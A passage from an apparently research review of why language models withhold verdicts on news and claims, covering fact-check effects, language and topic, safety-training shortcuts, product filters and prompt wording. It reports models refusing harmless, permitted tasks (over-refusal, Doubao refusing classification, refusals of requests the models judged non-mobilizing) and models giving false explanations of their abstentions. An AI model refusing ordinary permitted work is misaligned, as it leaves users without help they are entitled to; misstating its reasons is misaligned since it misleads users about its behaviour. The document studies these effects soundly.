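Most of that difference must come from hedging. Only 3% of all responses repeated the fabrication. Even if all of these concerned stories that nobody had checked, they would be only about 4% of the responses to such stories. Hedges would still make up roughly 20% of responses to unchecked stories, against at most 7% for checked ones. The researchers conclude that even a single fact-check can shift a model from hedging to outright rejection.

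The sensitivity of the topic does not easily explain this difference. All 63 stories came from political influence operations, so a filter that reacted to foreign propaganda should have affected fact-checked and unchecked stories alike. The researchers also found that models repeated the specific vocabulary of published corrections that were available during training. This suggests that in many of the cases where the models hedged, they would have given a verdict if their training data had contained a correction.

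The comparison has two weaknesses. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have spread widely, and those stories also attract denials and news coverage that could have helped the model. A better test would be to ask the model about the same story before and after the fact-check. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, did something like this and found that several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after it published its checks. Publishing a fact-check therefore doesn't always correct a chatbot's answers, although Full Fact studied wrong answers, not hedges.

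The other weakness is that this pattern doesn't show why a model hedges. A fact-check supplies both facts and an authority for the model to follow. Suppose alignment training had taught a model not to call a political story false without such an authority. That model would hedge on a fabrication, even one it could identify as false, and reject it only after a fact-checker had. Its hedges would follow the published evidence just as closely as those of a model that lacked the facts.

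### The language and topic of the prompt

The clearest signs that topic matters come from an older audit, *In generative AI we trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024). It tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, when they ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers wrote 25 statements on five topics: COVID-19, Russia's war against Ukraine, the Holocaust, climate change and LGBTQ+ debates. Each statement appeared in English, Russian and Ukrainian, once without a source and four times attributed to different sources, such as Russian officials or American social media users, for a total of 375 prompts per chatbot.

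ChatGPT and Bing Chat almost always said whether an English statement was true, false or borderline. Bing Chat gave no answer to 14% of the Russian prompts and 10% of the Ukrainian ones. It declined more often than ChatGPT even though it could search the web, so access to evidence did not guarantee an answer. Both were also more likely to give no answer about the Holocaust or the war in Ukraine than about climate change. The supposed source of the statement did not significantly affect how often they gave no answer.

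Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest that developers' guardrails, meaning restrictions on what a chatbot may say, limit its answers on sensitive topics. The Holocaust result supports this explanation. A lack of evidence is unlikely to explain why a chatbot would not say whether the Nazis used gas to murder Jews, because few events are better documented, and all the false statements in the test had circulated and been rebutted before 2021.

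It is less clear why Bing Chat left more prompts unanswered in Russian (14%) than in Ukrainian (10%). "No answer" included nonsense unrelated to the statement, which points to weak language skills, but these should have hurt Ukrainian more because training data contain far less Ukrainian than Russian. The researchers had expected that some chatbots might censor answers in Russian on topics sensitive for the Kremlin. But each language had only 125 prompts per chatbot, so the gap amounts to about five replies.

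Newer audits still find differences by language, but in the quality of the verdicts. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. When asked in Russian about wartime narratives, the Russian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation most strongly and the Ukrainian-oriented model least. Because the models shared a base, the later training must have caused much of the difference. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) audited six current models on US elections and found that accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16% in Spanish, often because answers left out details that a voter would need.

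### How fact-checked claims differ from articles

In the tests on both claims and news, models gave fewer verdicts on subjects that less has been written about. GPT-4o gave fewer verdicts on local news than on national news, and larger models gave fewer on claims about the Global South. The rates from the two kinds of tests aren't directly comparable, though, because LiveFact supplied headlines and most of the tests on claims supplied nothing beyond the claim.

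Fact-checkers also pick unusual claims. Qazi and colleagues drew their sample from 137,393 claims with a clear rating, 91% of which were false. A model that leans towards "false" would do far worse on a day's output from a real newspaper. Every claim in the collection also has a published ruling, which may be in the training data. Models would probably withhold verdicts more often on an article from this morning, because it has no such ruling.

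A short claim is harder to check than an article in one respect, because it can omit context that a model could use. The São Paulo claim is that 2.7 million people "here" live on a reduced emergency payment, but it omits the speaker and the date, which an article would normally include. Claims also lack a masthead, so none of the tests on news claims included questions about authenticity.

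## How alignment training could cause the refusals, and the rival explanations

The alignment explanation for missing verdicts rests on four premises. Alignment training rewards a model for caution on sensitive topics. News about wars, elections or named people looks sensitive. The caution carries over from dangerous requests to the harmless task of checking such news. The model would have judged the article correctly if it had answered. If all four hold, the missing verdict is a false refusal and not evidence that the model can't check facts.

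Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. A model might avoid questions about weapons but still check a report of an airstrike. Or it might refuse to check the report, then judge it incorrectly when pressed for an answer. In the second case, alignment training would have caused the refusal, but removing the caution would just lead the model to give a wrong answer.

### The LiveFact version

Xu and colleagues base their explanation on GPT-5.2's errors on fake claims. The model almost never called a fake claim real, but it withheld a verdict on about one in six. They call this "over-safety", or extreme "epistemic humility". They conclude that the most capable models can usually tell what is true, and that the remaining problem is how strictly developers set "alignment filters and refusal thresholds" for sensitive geopolitical news. They call the resulting loss to fact-checking an "alignment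 tax".

They use that phrase in two opposite senses. When discussing GPT-5.2, they use it for the verdicts that an aligned model withholds. Earlier in the same appendix, they use it for the poor performance of base models, arguing that Llama-3.1-8B already has the knowledge it needs and that alignment makes that knowledge accessible. Training could have both effects, but measuring a tax requires comparing the same model with and without the training. The researchers had no base version of GPT-5.2, which is a closed model.

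Another of the paper's comparisons, using Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, comes fairly close, and here the base version did return usable labels. Three days before the event, when "ambiguous" was usually the right answer in Inference mode, the base version scored 76% and the instruction-tuned version 65%. On the headline date, the tuned version scored 75% and the base version 55%. The tuned version seems to have given definite verdicts more readily, even when the evidence didn't yet support them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if alignment training made models less willing to give verdicts. However, the paper reports only the scores, not how often each version chose "ambiguous".

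"Over-safety" also differs from "epistemic humility" because it is a response to a topic that looks dangerous, rather than to thin evidence. LiveFact's Inference mode rewards humility. Comparing the answers GPT-5.2 gave with earlier and later evidence could help distinguish the two, but the researchers break down its errors for only one date. So it is unknown whether the 83 empty replies stayed empty when the model had more headlines to read.

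### How safety examples could spill over onto news

In safety training, developers show a model dangerous requests along with replies that decline them. The requests tend to share certain words, and the replies tend to share a stock opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model may learn to decline to assist with harm, as intended, but it may also learn a shortcut, which is to use that opening whenever those words appear. Both lessons lead the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the shortcut also leads it to refuse harmless requests that contain the same words.

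While developing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta measured how often the model refused harmless requests and found that the rate rose as more safety examples were added to the training. These refusals stayed rare for ordinary requests but were much more common for harmless requests that contained words typical of dangerous ones.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked for the part of the safety examples that teaches the shortcut. They split each safety reply into a stock refusal and the reason that follows it, then fine-tuned four small base models on different combinations of the two. Every training set had 1,024 ordinary requests with helpful replies and 256 dangerous requests. They tested the models on dangerous requests and on two published sets, XSTest and OKTest, of harmless questions that sound dangerous, like "How do I blow up a balloon?"

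The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows. The last column gives the model's rates on two sets of dangerous requests.

| Safety replies used in training | Harmless questions answered, XSTest | Harmless questions answered, OKTest | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 44% | 3% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% and 4% |
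| Refusal in 15 different wordings, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% and 5% |

Most safety replies in the original training data have the form in the top row, and training on that form gave the worst results on harmless questions. Leaving out the stock refusal made the model much more willing to answer them, but slightly less safe. The most surprising result is in the "Thank you for asking!" row. Opening the safety replies with that phrase, which isn't a refusal, did nearly as much damage as opening them with a refusal, so the repetition itself must be part of the problem.

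Kim and Kim also deleted words from the harmless questions to see which words most affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply. After training with stock refusals, the most influential word was a risky-sounding one in 48 of 79 XSTest questions and a word with no real bearing on the request in another 24. After training with reasons alone, the most influential word was a meaningful one in 78 of the 79.

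In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to the other questions, except those about money, changed much less. The share of harmless money questions it answered fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four. With 50 questions per word, choosing "money" rather than another word made a difference of three questions.

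Examples in the prompt can produce the same effect without alignment training. Kim and Kim gave a Llama-3.1-8B without that training five example exchanges, two of them about safety. The model answered 52% of the XSTest questions when the safety examples opened with a stock refusal, and 81% when they gave only reasons. A company's hidden instructions to its chatbot could therefore increase its false refusals without any change to the model.

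If a developer's safety examples often pair words such as "airstrike" or the names of political leaders with a stock refusal, the same process could produce refusals on war news. This is how Xu and colleagues explain the empty replies. But Kim and Kim did not test news, and they trained their models on 1,280 examples, far fewer than a commercial model is trained on. They also used how-to questions, whereas verifying an article requires a judgement about a text. They showed that training can make a single word trigger a refusal, but not whether "Gaza" or "Putin" does so in GPT-5.2.

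### How training against invented answers could teach "I can't confirm that"

Developers also train models not to make things up. One method is to collect questions the model gets wrong and replace its answers with "I don't know" or "I can't confirm that". Developers also include questions the model gets right, with its answers unchanged, so that it doesn't learn to decline everything. The method can work only if the model's internal computations differ between questions it should answer and questions it should decline.

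In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in two small open models. They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences based on the public database Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To sort the wrong answers by how the model had arrived at them, they blocked information from flowing from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the prediction changed.

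A large change meant that the wrong answer came from something the model associates with the name. "Chicago" is a typical example, because it is strongly linked to Obama but isn't his birthplace. A small change meant that the name had little influence and the model was more or less guessing, as it might about a Brenda Johnston it has no information about.

Inside Llama-3-8B, guesses looked different from correct answers, and existing detection methods separated the two with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same methods scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors based on associations, which looked much like correct answers. When trained to decline, the model learned to decline 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the association errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it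 recalls is true.

This matters for news because the type of error depends on how well known the subject is. For the least-known subjects, 94% of the Llama model's answers were guesses and 5% were correct. For the best known, 34% were guesses, 14% were association errors and 52% were correct. A model with this training should therefore often reply "I can't confirm that" to a story about a small-town harbour official, and less often to a story about a president, even if the story is false.

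Safety training would instead cause more refusals about presidents than about harbour officials, because presidents appear in more sensitive news. Training against invented answers better fits the earlier results, such as GPT-4o's many missing verdicts on local news. But a lack of knowledge alone would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that training caused it.

The two kinds of training could also reinforce each other. Son and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the two kinds of refusal overlap inside a model. Researchers can make a model refuse more or less by directly altering its internal computations, which suggests that its willingness to answer is partly separate from its knowledge.

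### Four rival explanations

A model that declines to verify the article about the transport minister and the missing 40 million euros may have too little evidence. In LiveFact's Classification mode, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 48% three days before the event to 76% on the headline date, although the claims, the question and the model stayed the same.

The knowledge cutoff is a special case of missing evidence. It can't explain why GPT-5.2 skipped some claims in LiveFact and not others, because all the events happened after the cutoff.

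The answer format may also explain the refusals. A prompt can encourage models to answer "ambiguous" by listing it as an option, or a length limit can cut off a reply before the verdict. LiveFact limited replies to 128 tokens, and Kimi-K2-Thinking's accuracy fell from 6.7% before the event to 0.2% on the headline date, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 27% to 20%. Both models probably reasoned for longer when they had more headlines to read, so fewer of their replies reached a label. The smaller gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 19% to 24%. If a length limit also caused GPT-5.2's empty replies, they should be most common for events with the longest lists of headlines, rather than for events with the most sensitive names.

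Finally, the refusal may come from a filter in the product. Companies can run separate software that screens requests and replies, and it can block an answer the model would have given. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, when they tested political requests on Chinese models. The service that runs Alibaba's Qwen sometimes returned an error code for a failed content inspection instead of a reply, and they counted these blocks as refusals. The phrase "alignment filters" in LiveFact could mean either such software or caution the model has learned. Xu and colleagues describe the empty reply both as a "system refusal" and as a result of the model's internal guardrails. They used GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's API, which rules out a filter in the ChatGPT app but not one on the API.

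These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one feature of the request and keeps the others fixed:

| Cause of the missing verdicts | Harmless topic, equally recent and obscure | Much better evidence | No "unknown" option | Same model, different access route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Many more verdicts | Little change | Most refusals remain | No change |
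| Training against invented answers | Little change | Many more verdicts | Fewer abstentions, more guesses | No change |
| Missing evidence | Little change | Many more verdicts | More guesses, often wrong | Change only if one route adds search |
| Knowledge cutoff | Little change | Many more verdicts | More answers that are out of date | Change only if one route adds search |
| Answer format | Little change | Little change, or fewer verdicts if the model runs out of room | Far fewer "ambiguous" replies, but cut-off replies remain | Change if the length limits or settings differ |
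| Filter in the product | Many more verdicts | Little change | Most refusals remain | Refusals disappear without the filter |

If a model gives a verdict on a football transfer but not on an equally recent and well-covered resignation, the topic probably affected its response. That alone would not show that alignment training was the cause, because a product filter could produce the same result. A researcher would have to run the same model with and without the filter to tell the two causes apart, which is possible only for models that anyone can download.

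It is hard to tell whether refusals come from training against invented answers or from a lack of evidence, because better evidence should produce more verdicts in both cases. The best test would be to ask the model about facts it demonstrably knows, before and after the training. If it began to decline questions it used to answer correctly, the training would be at fault.

Several causes can also act on the same request. A model might have just enough evidence to reject a story about a football club, but call a story about a war "ambiguous" on equally good evidence because it is more cautious about that topic. Either a less sensitive topic or stronger evidence would then produce a verdict, and a researcher who tested only one of these changes would blame the refusal on that factor alone.

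### Whether the topic alone can trigger a refusal

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, though not on news. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen engaged in lawful, peaceful politics. Half asked for help organising people, for example to sign a petition on election procedures, and half asked for help writing up a personal opinion on the same subjects. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The versions were set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place.

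The table shows how often the models refused the English versions:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising people | Writing up an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

When asked for help with a petition, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 supplied an organising plan for a Canadian city but declined for Chinese cities. Only the place names in the request changed, so neither a lack of evidence nor the answer format can explain the difference.

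Still, the results support only a narrow version of the premise that political news looks sensitive. The American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused only 0.5% of the requests to write up an opinion, although half of those opinions opposed a government. If elections and governments were enough to make these models cautious, they would have refused far more often. Nearly all of their refusals came when a request concerned both China and organising people.

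The experiment also doesn't show where the refusals come from. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, and a company can comply through training, filters or both. Two models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also refused more often when the setting was China (37% against 22%), which suggests that at least part of the effect is in the models themselves.

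### Whether the model could have answered

A refusal might also mean that a model has misread the request. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asking them only to classify whether each one involved organising people. Three of the models classified every request, and they correctly labelled 95% of the opinion requests as "non-mobilizing".

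The researchers compared these labels with the models' behaviour in the main experiment. The three models had refused 127 of the 618 cases that they labelled non-mobilizing, or 20.6%. The share was 35% for DeepSeek, 18% for Qwen3.8 Max and 8% for Kimi K2.6. A request can count twice for the same model because the researchers asked for each label in two wordings. In those 127 cases, the models refused even though they could distinguish criticism from organising.

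The fourth model, ByteDance's Doubao, refused even to classify some of the requests. It declined 61 of the 72 cases about political organising in China, but only one of its other 360 political cases. These refusals are the closest parallel to refusing to verify an article, because the model only had to judge a text, not help anyone act on it. Doubao classified non-political requests about organising people in China without difficulty, so it was able to do the task.

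Liu and colleagues call the 20.6% figure provisional, and it combines labels given in Chinese with refusals in English. A model may also label an essay "non-mobilizing" and still refuse for other reasons, such as the essay's criticism of the Chinese government.

A more serious problem for the alignment explanation is that sorting requests is much easier than checking news. A model that can tell an essay from a petition drive may still be unable to find out whether a minister resigned. The figure shows that a model can refuse a task it is able to do, but it doesn't show that this happens with news. Showing that would require measuring the model's accuracy on the same articles it refused.

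### Training that makes models readier to answer

Some parts of alignment training work against caution. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four small open models with their base versions. They took questions that a model answered correctly from memory, showed it a passage that argued for a wrong answer, and asked again. One passage argues that Virginia was the first US state because English settlers founded Jamestown there in 1607. (The correct answer is Delaware.)

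When the passage came in a separate user message, all four instruction-tuned models adopted the false answer more often than their base versions did, on all three sets of questions. On one set, the rate rose from 53% to 92% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 55% to 84% for Mistral-7B. A fake article pasted into a chatbot is a similar kind of passage, so instruction tuning might make a model more likely to accept the article as true, which is a different failure from refusing to judge it.

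The prompt probably exaggerated the effect. It told the models to answer "based on the document", so a model that follows instructions well should go along with the document. It also told them to pick one of the options, so none of them could decline. Han and colleagues later added a line telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On the same questions, GPT-4o's rate of accepting false answers fell by 69%, but the small open models' rates barely changed.

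Different stages of training can also have opposite effects on how often a model declines to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues studied this with Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Instruction tuning and then preference training made the model decline most kinds of unanswerable question more often, as the alignment explanation would predict. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, made the model decline less often. However, instruction tuning sharply reduced how often the model declined questions that leave out a necessary detail. The researchers suggest that the tuning examples contained too few such questions.

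The 24% drop in declining to answer among reasoning models fits this account. These models often wrote down doubts while working on a question but then gave a definite answer. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length, its accuracy improved, but it declined unanswerable questions no more often, and sometimes less often. The researchers suspect that training rewards confident answers.

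When the models tested in AbstentionBench declined to answer, they were usually right to. They were therefore not typically too cautious, at least on questions chosen to test uncertainty rather than safety. On "stale" questions, which news often raises, the more accurate models tended to decline less often.

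## Experiments that change the wording of the question

If a model declines to judge an article because of how the user asked, a different wording should produce a verdict on the same article. Researchers have tested this by keeping the content fixed and changing the prompt's instructions about which answers are allowed, how strictly an answer is required, or how cautious to be. Most of these tests used logic puzzles, trivia questions and short texts to be rated for offensiveness, rather than news articles. They can therefore show how strongly wording affects a model, but not how often it causes a refusal to verify news.

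### Adding an "unknown" option

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false. Half the puzzles come from FLD, a set of artificial statements such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness". The other half come from FOLIO, which uses ordinary language. The models answered each puzzle twice, once with only "true" and "false" as options and once with "unknown" (or "uncertain") as a third. Every puzzle had a definite answer, so the third option was always wrong.

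The last column of this table follows from the two before it:

| Model | Puzzles | Correct, two options | Correct, three options | Chose "unknown" | Selective accuracy, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
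| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

On average, the extra option reduced overall accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles.

The same change lowered accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by only 1.2 points. The effect was smaller probably because one of the listed answers to an exam question is always right, whereas a conclusion in a logic puzzle can be undetermined. News is more like the puzzles, since a report can be impossible to confirm or rule out. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, because GPT-5.4-nano answered only about half of one exam set correctly yet chose "unknown" for just 5.6% of those questions.

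To find out how much of the shift was real uncertainty, Ling and colleagues returned to the puzzles that the models had called "unknown" and asked for "true" or "false". The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of these puzzles and guesses the rest. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* = 0.32.

On this estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the puzzles they declined and would have been guessing on the rest. The share they could have solved ranged from about 5% (GPT-5.4-nano on FLD) to 67%, depending on the model and puzzle set. These figures may be too high, because the follow-up prompt removed an option and also told the model to pay more attention. It added that the puzzle could be "reasoned out", which revealed that "unknown" was wrong.

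The models showed some ability to tell when "unknown" was the right answer. On a separate set of puzzles whose conclusions were undetermined, they chose it 85.1% of the time. Selective accuracy also rose in all six rows of the table. Averaged over the rows, the models got 79% of the puzzles right when they had to answer all of them, and 91% of those they chose to answer when they could decline. For every 100 puzzles, the third option prevented about 15 errors and left about 35 puzzles without a verdict. By the earlier calculation, the option is worth offering only if a refusal does less than about 42% as much harm as an error.

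Ling and colleagues attribute more of the abstention to the list of answer options. They replaced "unknown" with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose these nearly as often. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that an extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called. But they still asked in the instructions whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so the random word was the only answer left for a model that judged the conclusion undetermined. A fairer test would have removed "undetermined" from the instructions as well.

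One example from Ling and colleagues suggests a different explanation for some of the shift. The premises of a FOLIO puzzle imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, which makes the conclusion "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" false. With three options, GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the premises required Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "uncertain". With two options, it answered "false". Ling and colleagues interpret this as the model suppressing the correct answer when it had three options. But its reasoning showed only that the conclusion was unproven, not that it was false. When a question has only two options, a model may call a claim false just because it can't prove it. In a news test with mostly fake articles, a model that did this could score well even if it couldn't tell real articles from fake ones.

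The researchers also asked the models why they had chosen "unknown". In 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and puzzle set, the models answered that the puzzle was unanswerable rather than too hard for them. Every puzzle had an answer, so this explanation was always wrong. A chatbot's explanation that there isn't enough information to verify an article is therefore weak evidence of why it refused.

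Some of the habit seems to come from instruction tuning. Ling and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest, the tuned version chose "unknown" more often than the base version, while in the two largest the rates were nearly equal. The three commercial models in the main test are among their makers' smaller models, so the most capable current models may be less affected. The exact rates may also differ in public use, because the researchers accessed the models through a partner company that ran its own copies, which they note performed very differently from the public versions.

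LiveFact's answer options could also explain some of GPT-5.2's "ambiguous" labels on fake claims, but not its empty replies, because an empty reply was not one of the options.

### Demanding a label

Prompts also differ in how strictly they require an answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of strictness on 16 open models. The tasks were rating a text's offensiveness, rating its politeness, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Unforced prompts only asked for a classification. Semi-forced prompts added "Only answer with the label", and forced prompts also added an instruction to pick one of the options.

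These are the refusal rates for four of the models. Those marked "about 0%" follow from the models' overall averages.

| Model and task | Unforced | Semi-forced | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, offensiveness | 60.92% | 84.69% | 84.01% |
| Llama3-8B, offensiveness | 54.64% | 8.44% | 7.40% |
| Qwen1.5-32B, offensiveness | 51.98% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Gemma2-9B, offensiveness | 39.65% | about 0% | about 0% |
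| Llama2-7B, inference | 8.55% | 7.77% | 10.35% |
| Llama3-8B, inference | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models refuse more when a prompt lets them answer at length. Most models that refused often fit this pattern, but Llama2-7B and the larger Llama2-13B refused more when the prompt restricted their answers. Llama2-13B refused 74% of the unrestricted prompts and about 94% of the restricted ones, with the second figure estimated from its overall average.

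Safety training is one explanation for missing verdicts that predicts refusals will persist when a model is forced to choose a label, and those of the Llama 2 models did. The refusals that disappeared in other models are harder to interpret. They may have been mild hedges that the demand for a label removed. They could also have come from safety training, if the models had learned to be cautious about offensive texts and the instruction to return only a label overrode that caution.

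Part of the difference may also be a counting error. The researchers' program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with certain words, including "no" followed by a comma or full stop. Two of the three unforced wordings began by asking, in effect, "Would this person classify the text as offensive or not offensive?" A model could reasonably reply "No, this person would not find it offensive", and the program would count that as a refusal. A reply that gave only a label would not be miscounted this way. The third unforced wording did not ask a yes-or-no question, and in the researchers' statistical analysis of all the replies it drew about as few refusals as the stricter prompts. The researchers did not have people check the counts, so the unforced rates in the table could be too high.

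#### Personas and the type of task

All the rates above come from prompts that asked how a particular kind of person would label the text. The researchers used 15 such personas, including "a Black person", "a Muslim person" and "an able-bodied person". They also ran the offensiveness task without a persona. Llama3-8B's refusal rate then fell from 23% to 9%, Qwen1.5-32B's from 17% to about zero, and Gemma2-9B's from 13% to about zero. Llama2-13B still refused 75% of the time.

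The refusal rate also varied with the persona. Averaged over the models and tasks, it was 14.67% for a Black person, 12.34% for a White person and 4.24% for an able-bodied person. But adding a persona changes the question as well as the wording, since asking whether a Black person would find a text offensive is different from asking whether it is offensive. There is also good reason for a model to be cautious about speaking for a whole group. The equivalent for news would be to ask whether a Muslim reader would believe an article, which is not a request to verify it.

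The task made more difference than the persona. With personas, the 16 models refused an average of 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 1.37% of the inference prompts. The models rarely refused to say how a Black person would judge whether one sentence follows from another, so naming a group was not enough by itself to cause refusals. They refused mainly when the text was sensitive and they had to judge it without clear criteria, whereas an inference question supplies both sentences and the answer depends on logic.

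Verifying an article falls between these tasks. A report of a massacre is at least as sensitive as an insult, but whether the massacre happened is a matter of fact. War news should therefore be refused about as often as offensive posts if sensitive text causes the refusals, and less often if the cause is a lack of clear criteria. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues can't separate the two causes, because their sensitive tasks were also the subjective ones.

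The models are also old and fairly small, so their refusal rates are not reliable estimates for current chatbots. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen almost never refused (Qwen2.5-32B never did), although Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma.

### Asking for caution

A user or developer can also tell a model to decline when it is unsure. This is useful only if the model then declines the questions it would have answered wrongly. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Refusal Index, which compares how likely a model is to decline each question with how likely it is to answer wrongly. The index is 1 if the two likelihoods rank the questions in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

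To estimate it, the researchers first let the model decline, then put the declined questions to it again with a prompt that requires an answer. Suppose a model receives 1,200 questions and declines 600, with these results:

| | Wrong when answered | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|
| Declined at first | 400 | 200 |
| Answered at first | 200 | 400 |

Of the 600 questions the model declined, 400 are ones it gets wrong. That number would be 300 if declining had nothing to do with knowledge, and 600 if the model declined only questions it gets wrong.

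To turn such counts into an index, Pan and colleagues assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the pull towards declining and one for the risk of error. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is *ρ*. The model declines when the first score passes a threshold, and its answer is wrong when the second score passes another. The researchers then find the *ρ* that best reproduces the four counts. When the model declines half the questions and would get half of them wrong, as here, the share that it both declines and would get wrong is

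1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π).

That share is 400 out of 1,200, or one third, so *ρ* is 0.5. A standard formula converts this to a correlation between rankings:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2) = 0.48.

Suppose a more cautious prompt makes the same model decline 900 questions. If *ρ* stays at 0.5, the model will get about 228 of the remaining 300 right and 72 wrong. Its selective accuracy rises from 67% to 76%, but it gives 172 fewer correct answers. Its index is still 0.48, because it declines more readily but is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

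This is close to what Pan and colleagues found with real models. They wrote four prompts for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The mildest told the model to answer only if it was confident, and all ten of its example questions came with answers. The strictest told it to prefer "unanswered" to the risk of a wrong answer, and marked six of the ten examples that way. Across the four prompts, the refusal rates of five models had an average standard deviation of 39% of their mean, while the figure for the index was only 9%. Gemma-3-12B was the least stable, at 23%. (The instruction and the examples changed together, so the test can't show which of them altered the refusal rate.)

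The index also varied a lot between models with similar refusal rates. GLM-4.5-Air declined 71% of the questions and had an index of 0.15, while Qwen2.5-72B declined 74% and had an index of 0.49. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% and scored 0.52, one of the two highest values. A model that refuses often can therefore be either good or poor at choosing which questions to refuse.

Five of the models also answered questions with documents supplied. Their average index was 0.32 when the answer was missing from the documents and 0.24 when the documents contradicted each other, compared with 0.48 when they answered questions about Wikipedia facts from memory. Early reports of a news event often conflict too, so a cautious prompt may work worst on breaking news.

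Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals. A model that declined articles because they mentioned a war, whether or not it could judge them, would probably have a low index. But so would a model with poor knowledge of its own limits, so the cause can't be determined from a low index alone.

Cautious prompts also do little to prevent the errors a model is most sure of. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with prompts that insisted on honesty to different degrees. It counted an error as confident if the model was surer of that answer than it was, on average, of its correct ones. Under every prompt, the models were less likely to decline to answer when the error was a confident one than when it was an ordinary one. A user who adds "say if you're not sure" may therefore lose some correct verdicts on real articles and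 still get a confident wrong one on a fake.

Prompts with the same meaning can have very different effects. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases of this prompt with the same answer format. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions.

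This seems to conflict with Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, who found that wording mattered less than the model, the task or the persona. But their ranking combined 16 models. Several almost never refused under any wording, and some reacted to strict prompts in opposite ways, so wording could have a weak effect on average and still strongly affect a particular model.

### Asking the model to confirm a claim

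People who suspect that a story is true may ask a chatbot to confirm it instead of asking whether it is true. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) suggests that this wording could affect how often models abstain. The researchers kept the evidence fixed and varied the hint given before the answer. In one version, a user insisted on a claim and asked the model to confirm it. When the evidence was neutral, this hint raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, compared with no hint. It hardly changed Gemma's rate, and Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the hint.

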